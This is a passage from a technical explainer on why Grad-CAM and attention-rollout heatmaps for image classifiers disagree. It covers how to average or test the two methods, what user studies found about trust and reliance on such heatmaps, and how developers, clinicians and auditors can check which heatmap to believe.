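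Grad-CAM and rollout use different quantities, so some of their errors may be independent. But both are computed from the same network on the same patch grid, and neither can show negative evidence. For example, a classifier might treat a litter tray next to a dog as strong evidence against "dog". The classification token might give the tray an attention weight of only 0.05, but the tray's value vector could be long enough to lower the dog score by 2.

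Rollout gives the tray a low score because its weight is small, and Grad-CAM gives it zero because of the ReLU. Both heatmaps may be brightest on the dog and agree almost perfectly. If the model labels the picture "cat" by a margin of 1, the tray could be the reason for the error, yet it is dark in both heatmaps. Han and colleagues describe a similar limit for gradient methods that drop the sign, which cannot recover a model's negative weights.

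Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to control how much explanations disagree when training a model. Bove and colleagues find this surprising, since people normally use explanations to learn about a model and don't change the model to suit the explanations. Such a model might be easier to explain, but agreement that was a training goal is weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

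### Averaging the heatmaps

To average the two heatmaps in the four-patch example, we first scale each so that its patches add up to 1:

| Patch | Rollout | Grad-CAM for "dog" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Cat | 0.43 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Grass | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Sky | 0.13 | 0 | 0.07 |

The dog's 0.54 in the combined heatmap mixes the share of information that reached the classification token with a measure of what raised the dog score, so it measures neither. The heatmap looks like a sensible compromise because the dog is brightest, but it ranks the cat above the grass even though the cat lowered the dog score and the grass raised it slightly. A deletion test for "dog" would remove the cat second, and the score might go up.

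The average also depends on how the heatmaps are scaled. If we instead scale the highest value in each heatmap to 1, the dog averages 0.73 and the cat 0.50, a much smaller relative lead. When the patches in each heatmap add up to 1, the more concentrated heatmap, usually Grad-CAM on a ViT-B/16, has more influence on the brightest region.

*A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020) gives a mathematical reason for averaging. If there is one true heatmap and we measure error as the mean squared difference from it, then:

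error of the average = average error of the methods − variance between the methods

The average is therefore better than a typical method whenever the methods differ, but not necessarily better than the best one. If Grad-CAM's heatmap in the table were the true answer for "dog", its error would be 0, rollout's would be 0.174, and the average heatmap's would be 0.043. That is half the typical error of 0.087, but a user who wanted to know about "dog" would do better with Grad-CAM alone. Averaging also can't remove an error that both methods share, such as the missing litter tray.

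The paper assumes that all the methods are equally good estimates of the same true explanation, which is hard to defend for Grad-CAM and rollout. If the two methods measure different things, there are two true heatmaps, and averaging the methods' outputs doesn't estimate either one.

*Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) tested averaging the heatmaps from seven methods on a ResNet-18, including Grad-CAM, RISE, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, the average had a better insertion score than any of the seven. Three of the methods, including Integrated Gradients, had slightly better deletion scores than the average but much worse insertion scores.

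Mahlau and Nolde conclude that the average is better overall than any individual heatmap, which is reasonable if insertion and deletion matter equally. Their result gives less support for averaging Grad-CAM with rollout. They used a ResNet-18, which has no attention matrices, so they could not have included rollout. The methods they combined also all explain the output for a chosen class, which rollout does not do.

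A method can also combine attention and gradients before it produces a heatmap. *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that many class-specific methods are not constrained to follow how attention passes through the layers. Gradient attention rollout, which already works along these lines, can remove the cat's main path in the four-patch example, while averaging the finished heatmaps leaves the cat in second place. The combined calculation may still be inaccurate, but it has a clear target, so it can be tested.

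### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

Averaging the two heatmaps hides their disagreement, which some researchers consider useful. Bove and colleagues describe proposals to treat the level of disagreement as a measure of uncertainty and show it to users. They also mention researchers who treat disagreement as a sign that the classifier lacks robustness and use it as a starting point for an audit.

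Mahlau and Nolde tested a version of this idea by penalising pixels on which their seven heatmaps disagreed. Each pixel's score was its average minus half the standard deviation across the heatmaps:

| Images | Measure | Average | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.3808 | **0.3896** |
| ImageNet | Deletion (lower is better) | **0.0296** | 0.0298 |
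| Traffic signs | Insertion | 0.6740 | **0.6798** |
| Traffic signs | Deletion | 0.0667 | **0.0657** |

The penalty helped in three of the four comparisons, but the gains were small. Its size was chosen on ImageNet and kept for the traffic signs, so the traffic-sign results are the fairer test. Several other formulas that took disagreement into account did worse than a plain average, including one with an insertion score of only 0.2646 on ImageNet.

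With only two heatmaps, this penalty gives each patch a score halfway between the average and the lower of its two values. In the four-patch example, the cat falls from 0.22 to 0.11 and the grass from 0.17 to 0.14, so the grass moves into second place. This improves the combined heatmap for "dog", but only because Grad-CAM gave the cat zero. A patch that Grad-CAM wrongly scored as zero would get the same penalty.

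These results concern uncertainty about the explanation and don't show that the classifier is more likely to be wrong when the heatmaps disagree. To test that, researchers would have to compare its error rates on images with high and low disagreement. Grad-CAM and rollout are poorly suited to this test because they can disagree even when both are accurate. In the four-patch example, whether they disagree depends on which class the user asks about, although the network's confidence stays the same.

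Disagreement may also depend on what the image shows. Poolpol and colleagues found that heatmaps varied more between methods for an MRI scan without a lesion than for one with a malignant lesion, and they attribute this to the scan having no specific region to mark. A user who took that disagreement as a warning could doubt a correct "no lesion" result.

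## How people respond to conflicting heatmaps

A user who sees Grad-CAM mark the dog and attention rollout mark the cat may doubt one of the heatmaps, both of them, or the label "dog". Experiments on how people respond to heatmaps often measure only one of these reactions, so it matters which one.

### Trust in the prediction, trust in the heatmap, and reliance

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. Trust is a user's willingness to delegate something and accept the risk, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, such as its competence or reliability. A user can trust a prediction and a heatmap to different degrees. For example, someone may accept the label "dog" because the classifier is usually right, and still think neither heatmap explains it.

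Reliance is what the user does with the model's advice, and it can differ from the trust the user reports. A doctor who rates their trust in a program at 4 out of 10 may still accept its findings at the end of a long shift. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means disregarding correct advice. For example, a user under-relies on the classifier if they believe the rollout heatmap, conclude that the classifier mistook the cat for a dog, and reject a correct label.

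Each of the three needs its own standard:

| What we measure | Example | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the prediction | How sure the user is that "dog" is correct | How often such predictions are correct |
| Trust in a heatmap | How sure the user is that Grad-CAM's heatmap is the more faithful one | How often it wins a test on the model |
| Reliance | Whether the user accepts "dog" | Whether the label was correct |

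### Calibration for competing heatmaps

Trust calibration means matching the level of trust to how trustworthy the thing trusted is. For two competing heatmaps, A and B, we can define it using the user's confidence that A is more faithful. The user is well calibrated if, for every level of confidence c:

share of pairs that A wins, among pairs with confidence c = c

Suppose a user compares Grad-CAM with rollout on 100 photographs. For each one, she states how confident she is that Grad-CAM's heatmap is more faithful to the predicted class. A deletion test with attention masking then determines which heatmap is more faithful.

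| Her confidence in Grad-CAM | Photographs | Grad-CAM wins | Share of wins | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 30 points too high |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | None |
| 30% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30 points too low |

Grad-CAM wins just as often when she doubts it as when she is almost certain, so her confidence doesn't help predict whether it will win on a particular photograph. She is off by 18 points on average, ignoring the direction of the errors. Her average confidence of 66% is close to Grad-CAM's 60 wins out of 100 only because her errors partly cancel out.

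A second user who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, although he can't tell which photographs favor Grad-CAM either. A third user says 80% for 50 photographs, of which Grad-CAM wins 40, and 40% for the other 50, of which it wins 20. She is also perfectly calibrated, and her answers are more useful because they separate the photographs on which Grad-CAM usually wins from those on which it usually loses.

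The Brier score measures both calibration and this ability to separate cases. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if Grad-CAM wins and 0 if it loses, so lower scores are better. The first user scores 0.294, the second 0.24 and the third 0.20. The first user would have scored better by ignoring the heatmaps and always saying 60%.

This kind of calibration depends on the test. An insertion test might give Grad-CAM 50 wins instead of 60, and a user well calibrated for the original test would be overconfident on the insertion test. Tests that track the score for one class also put rollout at a disadvantage. The question "Which heatmap is more faithful?" is too vague to have a correct answer unless the experimenter names the test.

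A win also means only that one heatmap did better than the other. On the foot ulcer photographs, both methods appear to have ranked the pixels worse than chance. A user could know exactly how often Grad-CAM wins there and still trust both heatmaps too much, so researchers should also ask how often each one beats a random ranking.

### Two heatmaps or two models

Sometimes the conflict is between two models. Suppose one text classifier labels a hotel review as fake and another labels it as genuine, and each highlights the words that support its label. Exactly one label is right. If the two classifiers are equally accurate, each is right in half the cases where they disagree, even if both are right 80% of the time overall. A user who sees the disagreement has good reason to lower her confidence in the first label from 80% to 50% and read the review again.

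The two sets of highlighted words don't have to conflict at all, because each can be a correct account of its own model.

A second heatmap for the same prediction doesn't provide a second prediction of the label. Rollout can be brightest on a cat without supporting the label "cat". If the classifier is right 80% of the time, a user should remain 80% confident in its label when the heatmaps disagree, unless someone has shown that its error rate is higher in those cases.

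A second model's opposing case can reduce over-reliance for a good reason: it is evidence that the first label may be wrong. If a second heatmap made users equally hesitant, they might just reject correct labels more often. We can't determine from an experiment with dissenting models whether dissenting heatmaps would reduce over-reliance or have this other effect.

### What the available experiments cover

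Three studies each cover part of the problem. Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists to choose between conflicting explanations, but not explanations of images. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested whether heatmaps helped medical staff judge a program's findings on chest X-rays. Ventura and colleagues compared people's trust in a skin-lesion classifier with its actual performance.

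| Study | Conflicting explanations of one prediction | Image heatmaps | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishna and colleagues | Yes | No | Which explanation people said they would rely on |
| Kayser and colleagues | Not deliberately | Grad-CAM | Reliance, and the accuracy of people's decisions |
| Ventura and colleagues | No | Integrated Gradients | Calibration of trust in the predictions |

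None of the three studies measured people's calibration after showing them two conflicting heatmaps of the same image. The two image studies used convolutional networks as classifiers, so they couldn't have compared Grad-CAM with rollout.

### How data scientists chose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues ran their study online with 25 people who worked with explanation methods or machine learning, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Of the 25, 12 had also taken part in the earlier interviews about what counts as disagreement.

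Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. Both charts in a pair explained the same neural network prediction about a criminal defendant by showing how much each of seven features, such as age or number of earlier crimes, counted for or against it. The researchers told participants to assume that the network had correctly predicted a high risk of reoffending, so participants only had to choose between explanations, without judging whether to trust the prediction.

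In 68% of their answers, participants said that the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They saw some disagreement in another 28% and none in 4%. According to the main text, the researchers had selected pairs that disagreed strongly. But in an appendix to the 2022 version, they wrote that they chose the defendants with the *highest* rank correlation between the explanations, which would have made the pairs as similar as possible. Given how much disagreement the participants saw, "highest" is probably an error.

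Participants who saw at least some disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on, or answered "it depends". They answered "it depends" in 38% of cases, for example because they wanted to see more information, ask an expert or combine the two explanations. Those who did choose clearly favoured some methods over others, picking KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements it appeared in and gradients multiplied by the input in only 7.0%.

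Most of their reasons fell into three groups:

| Reason for choosing an explanation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method is newer or has a better theory | 33% | "gradient explanations are more unstable" |
| The explanation fits the participant's intuition | 32% | "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification" |
| LIME and SHAP suit tabular data | 23% | "I use LIME for structured data" |

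The first and third reasons concern a method's reputation, and someone could give them without looking at the charts. The second concerns whether the explanation is plausible. One participant noticed that gradients multiplied by the input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of bias in the data, which is a better use of a surprising explanation than rejecting it.

All three reasons have counterparts for heatmaps. A user could choose rollout because it is newer than Grad-CAM or was designed for transformers, or choose Grad-CAM because its heatmap covers the dog. None of these reasons involves the model that made the prediction. A theoretical reason can be good if the theory covers the network, as it does for HiResCAM on some convolutional networks, but a recent publication date doesn't show that a method is faithful to the model.

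The best-known figure from the study is that 86% of participants used ad hoc heuristics or didn't know how to resolve disagreements. It doesn't come from the choices between bar charts. At the end, the researchers asked about the participants' own work. Five of the 25 had never used explanation methods, and one declined to answer. Of the other 19, 14 had seen explanations disagree in their work, and only these 14 count towards the figure:

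| How they resolved disagreements at work | Share of the 14 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rules, such as a favourite method or the one that is easiest to implement | 50% | 7 |
| No clear way | 36% | 5 |
| Another measure, such as fidelity | 14% | 2 |

The 86% is 12 people, just under half of all participants. Still, only two of the 14 mentioned measuring anything, which is striking, especially as the researchers recruited through groups and mailing lists on explainable machine learning. People who had never heard of a deletion test might do no better, but the study didn't include any.

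The choices can't show whether participants were well calibrated, because they didn't rate their confidence and the researchers didn't test which explanation in each pair was more faithful to the network. Choosing between two charts of seven features also differs from comparing two overlays, where a bright area on the dog can convince a user before they have thought about the methods. But 11 of the 19 participants used explanations for images at work, so their answers about daily practice have some bearing on heatmaps.

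### Heatmaps on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues studied reliance directly by asking 85 doctors and medical students trained in reading chest X-rays to judge 80 X-rays each. Most were not specialist radiologists. For every X-ray, a program suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The researchers selected the cases so that the program was right 70% of the time.

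Participants saw 80 cases in four blocks of 20. In one block they saw only the program's suggestion. In the others they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation, or both. The researchers told them that each block used a different AI model, although the same classifier made all the predictions. To keep participants attentive, the researchers doubled the pay of the 20% who performed best.

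The heatmaps came from a DenseNet whose feature maps have only 7 by 7 values, so each value covers about 2% of the image. Kayser and colleagues chose Grad-CAM because it was widely used and had been the most accurate of the common methods in earlier work on medical images. They also compared it by eye with four related methods, including HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++. So they settled any disagreement between heatmaps, partly by appearance, before the participants saw one. Many products probably do the same, and their users never learn that another method would have produced a different heatmap.

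Three experienced radiologists rated every explanation for correctness on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating measures whether the explanation is medically accurate, not whether it is faithful to the classifier. Splitting the explanations at the median gives four situations:

| | Suggestion is wrong | Suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Poorly rated explanation** | "Revealing": it can help the user notice the error | "Confusing": the user may reject a correct finding |
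| **Highly rated explanation** | "Misleading": the user may accept a wrong finding | "Convincing": it can help the user accept a correct finding |

Averaged over all cases, the four blocks did not differ significantly in how often participants judged the finding correctly. The differences appeared once the researchers separated the cases. The explanation "matches" the suggestion in this table if both are good or both are bad:

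| Cases | Comparison | Difference in participants' accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Heatmap against written explanation | +6.2 |
| Explanation doesn't match | Heatmap against no explanation | −4.9 |
| Explanation matches | Heatmap and text against no explanation | +6.3 |
| Explanation matches | Heatmap and text against heatmap alone | +4.5 |

The last two rows imply that a matching heatmap alone improved accuracy by only about 1.8 points. A heatmap that didn't match lowered accuracy by more than that. The p-values for the 4.9 and 6.2 figures are reported only as below 0.05, before any adjustment for the number of comparisons, so these figures are less certain than the 6.3, which has a p-value below 0.005.

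Participants' opinions of the explanations didn't match how useful the explanations were. On average, they ranked the program with written explanations first and the one with heatmaps last, behind even the one with no explanation. They also believed that the program with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. Yet when the program's suggestion was wrong, they did better with heatmaps than with text. With text they agreed with the program 67.3% of the time, compared with 63.8% on average in the other blocks. Text would have come out ahead in a survey that measured only trust, even though it led to more over-reliance.

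Despite this result, a faithful heatmap can sometimes make a radiologist less accurate. Suppose a classifier correctly labels an X-ray "pneumonia", but because of a hospital's marker in the corner of the image. A faithful heatmap highlights the corner, so a radiologist would rate it poorly and may reject the correct finding. The heatmap still reveals that the classifier relies on the marker and could fail at another hospital. An unfaithful heatmap that highlighted the lung would have led her to the right answer but hidden this problem.

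If two heatmaps conflict, one may be medically sensible while the other isn't. We don't know which one a doctor would follow, because the study's participants saw only one heatmap at a time. But suppose every case came with one of each. A doctor who always believed the sensible heatmap would accept every suggestion and be right 70% of the time, the same as the program, while a doctor who always believed the other would reject every suggestion and be right 30% of the time. The pair would be useful only if the doctor had some other way of telling which heatmap to believe.

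The blocks with both a heatmap and text came closest to showing two explanations at once. They produced the best results when the explanation matched the suggestion, and Kayser and colleagues think participants combined the two kinds of evidence. However, the radiologists rated each combination as a whole, so the results don't show what happened when the text and heatmap indicated different parts of the lung.

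The setting also limits what the study can show. The participants were volunteers who worked online without real patients, and the researchers didn't follow them over time. The researchers chose cases to include explanations of every quality in similar numbers, so misleading or confusing explanations might be more or less common in a hospital.

### Telling lay users about a classifier's limits

Ventura and colleagues preregistered their study and ran it online in October 2025 with 418 adults in the UK. Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score for how familiar the picture was to the classifier, and an Integrated Gradients heatmap that included an expert's outline of the lesion.

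For each lesion, participants used sliders to rate their trust in the prediction, the prediction's trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The 10% with the best accuracy estimates could earn a bonus. Participants didn't have to decide whether a lesion needed a doctor's attention, so the study measured trust but not reliance.

The researchers varied what participants learned beforehand:

| Introduction | What participants saw |
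|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One of each |
| Limitations | One of each, and a demonstration that small distortions of a picture can greatly change the prediction and the heatmap |

They also divided the lesions into five packages of 15, with different mixes of correct and incorrect predictions. Each participant got one introduction and one package, so each combination had about 17 people.

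Calibration was the distance between a participant's judgement and a measure of the classifier's performance, such as its accuracy on the package that participant saw. Compared with low information, the limitations introduction significantly affected calibration on three of six performance measures for ratings of individual predictions, and on four of six for accuracy estimates. It didn't reliably affect answers to a general questionnaire about trust in the system once the researchers accounted for how trusting people were to begin with. Whether the examples were positive or negative didn't matter either.

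The packages seemed to matter much more. They explained 30.6% of the variation in calibration for the trust ratings, and the introductions added only 3.2%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that participants noticed how good the predictions in their package were. But part of the packages' effect on calibration is built into the measure. Someone who answers 70 for every lesion without looking is off by 5 points in a package with 75% accuracy and by 15 in one with 55% accuracy, so the package changes their calibration even though they noticed nothing. The effect on the raw trust ratings is better evidence of what participants noticed, and there the packages explained only 6.4% of the variation.

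The averages need similar care. Trust in the predictions averaged 70 out of 100, and under all five introductions it did not differ significantly from the accuracy participants had experienced. Ventura and colleagues warn that this match may be due to chance. An average can also be close to the right figure when the individual judgements are useless, as they were for the first user in the Grad-CAM example.

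The study found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 lesions. But its attempt to model this directly didn't give reliable estimates, so people may have learned something the study couldn't detect. Fifteen lesions is also little practice, particularly if users don't find out which predictions were correct.

Participants rated trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy on separate sliders but hardly distinguished between them, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. Participants in an experiment with conflicting heatmaps would have to make an even finer distinction, between trust in the label and trust in each explanation of it. Asking them to pick a heatmap and bet on the result of a test might work better than adding another slider.

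Every package included some conflicting information. In one example, the melanoma score was 98 and the heatmap overlapped the expert's outline by 90%, but the reliability score was only 11. These signals don't contradict each other, because a classifier can be confident about a picture that is unlike its training data. Similarly, Grad-CAM and rollout can differ and both be correct, because they measure different things. However, the reported models compare introductions and packages, so they don't show how people reacted to these particular lesions.

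The 90% overlap could also give users a false sense of security, because it measures only plausibility. Drawing the expert's outline on the heatmap encourages them to judge the heatmap by how well it matches the outline.

Of these studies, the demonstration in the limitations introduction came closest to showing people conflicting heatmaps. Participants learned that a slight rotation, blur or change in brightness could alter the heatmap of the same lesion. But the classifier received a different picture each time, and its prediction could change too, so all of the heatmaps might have been faithful. When Grad-CAM and rollout disagree, the picture and the prediction stay the same, and the user has to work out whether the two methods measure different things or one of them is wrong.

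## Deciding which heatmap to trust

A user who can run the classifier can test two conflicting heatmaps instead of choosing by eye. The procedure below combines published recommendations with inferences from how Grad-CAM and attention rollout work.

| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State the question the heatmap should answer | Published |
| 2 | Rule out plain rollout if the question is why the model chose this class and not another | Inferred from rollout's formula |
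| 3 | Record the exact version of each method | Published |
| 4 | Test both methods against random heatmaps on your own model and images, removing patches in more than one way | Published, but the pass rule is inferred |
| 5 | Mask the disputed regions in the image at hand | Published for single images, inferred for disputed regions |
| 6 | If the results conflict, or neither method beats random, report the matter as unresolved | Inferred |

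### The question and the version

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose recording the audience, task and model that an explanation is meant for. For the image of the dog and the cat, the user might want to know which regions raised the dog score, why the model chose "dog" over "cat", or which patches the classification token drew on. Plain rollout can help only with the last question, because its heatmap is the same for both classes. Gradient attention rollout can be used for the other two.

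For the choice of "dog" over "cat", the gradient in Grad-CAM or gradient attention rollout should come from the difference between the two scores.

The record of each version should list every setting that a caption needs. Wall and colleagues add that the chosen features must suit the claim. A claim about a place in the image, for example, needs features with a defensible link to that place. It is best to settle on the version before looking at the disputed image, so that nobody can pick the most convincing heatmap afterwards.

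### Testing both methods against random heatmaps

The user might test both methods on 200 photographs similar to the disputed one, preferably with two animals in each. For each photograph, she runs a deletion test with each method's heatmap and with 20 random rankings, then subtracts the area under each heatmap's deletion curve from the average area for the random rankings. A method beats random if the 95% confidence interval for its average difference lies above zero. These numbers are a reasonable starting point, not a published standard.

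She should repeat the test with a second way of removing patches, because Poolpol and colleagues found that heatmaps beat a random baseline much more clearly when patches were removed by attention masking than when they were blacked out.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) shows how black patches can spoil a test. A ResNet-50 labelled a partly blacked-out photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of black squares. On ImageNet photographs, its labels had little connection to the picture once a quarter of it was black.

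With a small ViT, they dropped the patch tokens instead, which affects the remaining tokens in the same way as masking attention from the first layer onwards. The ViT mostly kept its label or chose a related one. They also removed the regions that LIME ranked highest. On the ResNet, this changed the label about as often as removing the regions ranked highest by random explanations. On the ViT, removing the regions from LIME's explanations of that same model changed the label most often, so the test could separate good explanations from random ones.

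This comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches, but *LibraGrad* (2024) gives reasons to avoid painting patches black on a ViT too. If a patch is already black, painting it removes nothing. The network may also use a patch's token as working space for other calculations, and the token remains available after the patch is painted.

Researchers disagree on how well an ordinary ViT handles missing patches. Jain and colleagues retrained a ViT with half of the patches missing and found little change. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that fine-tuning with missing patches made attention masking significantly more effective. A user can check her own model by masking random background patches. If the predicted label often changes, attention masking disturbs the model too much to test the heatmaps reliably. Fine-tuning may help,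 but it produces a different model from the one the heatmaps explain.

### Masking the disputed regions

A method that beats random on 200 photographs can still be wrong about one of them. For a test on a single image, Jain and colleagues use a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. Masking the owner shows whether the label depends on the person, and masking the snout shows how much it depends on that part of the dog. The same test works on regions that two heatmaps disagree about. Suppose the classifier gives these probabilities for the picture of the dog and the cat:

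| Masked region | Probability of "dog" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | |
| Dog | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Cat | 0.86 | +0.06 |

The "dog" label depends heavily on the dog, and the cat makes it slightly less likely. This supports Grad-CAM's heatmap for "dog". It contradicts a rollout heatmap captioned "why the model predicted 'dog'", but not one presented as a summary of attention.

Changes in probability can understate an effect when the probabilities are close to 1. If the classifier has only two classes, the gap between their scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "dog". The gap is 1.39 for the complete picture, −0.85 without the dog and 1.82 without the cat. On this scale, the cat's effect is about a fifth of the dog's, compared with about an eighth in probabilities.

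The test also needs a control for size. If the dog covers 50 patches and the cat 20, masking the dog removes much more of the picture. Masking several random sets of 50 background patches provides this control. If that also lowers the probability to about 0.35, the fall to 0.30 is weak evidence that the dog matters.

Another solution is to choose the regions from the heatmaps instead of outlining the animals. The user takes the 20 brightest patches of each heatmap, removes any that appear in both, and masks each remaining group in turn. The two groups are then the same size, and the user doesn't have to assume that the classifier relies on whole animals.

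### When either of two cues is enough

Now suppose the dog in the picture is on a red lead. Grad-CAM marks the dog and gradient attention rollout marks the lead. The middle column shows a classifier for which either cue is enough, and the right column shows one that needs both:

| Masked region | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dog | 0.77 | 0.25 |
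| Lead | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Dog and lead | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the middle column, each heatmap marks a cue that can support the label by itself, so masking one region at a time makes both heatmaps look wrong. The separate drops in probability add up to only 0.05, while masking both regions together lowers it by 0.60. In the right column, masking only the dog lowers the probability by 0.55 and masking only the lead lowers it by 0.52. These drops add up to 1.07, far more than the joint drop of 0.60. A user who masked only the dog might wrongly conclude that the lead hardly mattered, because that drop is already close to the joint one.

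Such backup cues seem to be common. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) searched for the smallest sets of patches from which convolutional networks could confidently classify an image. It found about two sets per image when the sets could not share any patches, and about five when they could share one.

Heatmaps are a poor guide to these cases. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a user study in which people predicted how a network would behave when part of such an image was covered. Grad-CAM did not significantly change their accuracy compared with no explanation, but a diagram showing several sufficient sets of patches raised it from 57% to 86%. Lago and colleagues note that the diagrams also took people 140% longer to use.

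The user should therefore mask the disputed regions separately and together. Even that can miss a third cue. If the lawn is also enough for the model to predict "dog", the probability may stay near 0.80 with both the dog and the lead masked. A small drop shows only that the rest of the picture was sufficient, not that the masked region was irrelevant.

If the results remain unclear, the report should include all of them and state that the test did not show which region the label depends on. Choosing the better-looking heatmap at this point would bring back the problem the test was meant to avoid.

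### Why use a heatmap at all?

A heatmap adds very little for one image and two named regions if the user can mask those regions. A user who already suspects that the lawn influenced the prediction can mask it without making a heatmap first.

Heatmaps are more useful when the user doesn't know what to mask. Masking each patch in turn takes 196 runs for a ViT with 196 patches, and it misses cues that have a backup elsewhere in the image. Masking every pair takes another 19,110 runs, and larger groups soon become impossible to cover. A heatmap can narrow the search and may highlight something the user had not considered, such as a watermark.

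Grad-CAM is also fast. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) timed several methods on a ResNet-50. Grad-CAM took on the order of 0.01 seconds per image, while LIME, which masks regions many times over, took on the order of 10 seconds. At those speeds, 100,000 images would take about 17 minutes with Grad-CAM and more than 11 days with LIME. A user can run Grad-CAM on the whole collection, then mask regions only in images whose heatmaps look suspicious.

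### A developer looking for a spurious cue

A developer who suspects that a dog classifier relies on lawns has full access to the model, so she can carry out every step. Her question is about the whole collection of photographs, and an implausible heatmap is a useful lead. She could run Grad-CAM for "dog" on all the validation photographs and sort them by how much of the heatmap falls outside the dog.

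She then masks the lawn in a few hundred photographs, and the same number of other background patches as a control. If the average probability of "dog" falls from 0.88 to 0.60 without the lawn but only to 0.85 in the control, the classifier depends on lawns. If masking the lawn hardly changes the probability, she should also mask the dog and leave the lawn visible. The lawn alone is enough if the classifier still predicts "dog", and she would have missed this by masking only the lawn.

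The last check is to test the model on photographs of dogs indoors. Lower accuracy on these would be a reason to collect more indoor training pictures. Plain rollout is less useful for this purpose because it may highlight a lawn that had no effect on the label.

### A clinician reading one case

A radiologist with a single X-ray and two conflicting heatmaps usually can't mask patches or run 200 other cases, so the hospital or supplier has to do steps 3 and 4 before the software is in use. If neither has, the radiologist should treat the disagreement as unresolved and judge the X-ray as she would without the heatmaps. Choosing the heatmap that covers the lesion she suspects would add no evidence to her own opinion.

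If the software lets her mask a region, the result shows what the classifier depends on, not whether the patient has pneumonia. What she fills the region with also matters more than in ordinary photographs, because dark areas of an X-ray carry medical information. Painting over a dark region with black may leave much of its content in place.

A hospital may do better to hide heatmaps that have not passed a test. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists performed worse when researchers deliberately gave them incorrect computer marks.

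### An auditor given the supplier's heatmap

An auditor has to consider how the supplier chose the heatmap. If a supplier tries 20 versions of Grad-CAM, and each has a 10% chance of marking the expected region by chance alone, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, assuming the versions are independent. Versions run on the same network tend to produce similar heatmaps, so the real figure would be lower, but the supplier could still present a lucky result as typical.

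The auditor should choose the images herself and have the supplier commit to one version before anyone sees the heatmaps. She should also ask which other versions the supplier tried and how the chosen one compares with random heatmaps.

With full access, she can then mask the disputed regions. With access only to the classifier's inputs and outputs, she can't compute Grad-CAM or rollout or use attention masking, but she can paint over the regions with several fills and compare the effect with that of painting over random regions of the same size. If the supplier allows neither, she should state in her report that the heatmap is not evidence of what the classifier relied on.

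### What the supplier should document

Clinicians and many auditors depend on the supplier's documentation. Boggust and colleagues propose a standard form for it, the saliency card, which describes a heatmap method by ten attributes. They provide a card for Grad-CAM, but their comparisons do not include attention rollout, so the rollout entries below are inferred from its formula and from earlier tests. Some of the Grad-CAM entries also draw on those tests.

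| Attribute | What the card describes | Grad-CAM | Plain rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determinism | Whether repeated runs give the same heatmap | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperparameter dependence | Settings someone has to choose | Layer, interpolation | Heads, residual weight, layers |
| Model agnosticism | What the method needs from the model | Gradients and a convolutional layer | Attention weights |
| Computational efficiency | Computing time | About 0.01 seconds on a ResNet-50 | Needs timing |
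| Semantic directness | How simple the meaning of a score is | Positive part of gradient-weighted features | Attention multiplied across layers |
| Input sensitivity | Response to changes in the image that affect the output | Less tested than Integrated Gradients | Needs testing |
| Label sensitivity | Response to a different target class | Expected, but can fail | None |
| Model sensitivity | Response to changes in the model | Passed randomisation tests | None for the final classifier |
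| Minimality | How few unnecessary regions are bright | More concentrated on a ViT-B/16 | More diffuse on a ViT-B/16 |
| Perceptual correspondence | Whether what people see matches the scores | Needs testing | Needs testing |

A supplier can't reuse the existing Grad-CAM card for a ViT (third row) because the card assumes a convolutional layer, and a standard ViT has none after the step that creates the patches. A ViT card would also need the features, token handling and other settings that Wall and colleagues list.

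Boggust and colleagues discussed the cards with nine people, including researchers, a consultant, a computational biologist and a radiologist. The eight who had already used heatmap methods had chosen them because they were popular, and two also mentioned that they were easy to implement. With the cards, participants ranked the attributes by how much they mattered to their work and could pick a suitable method within minutes.

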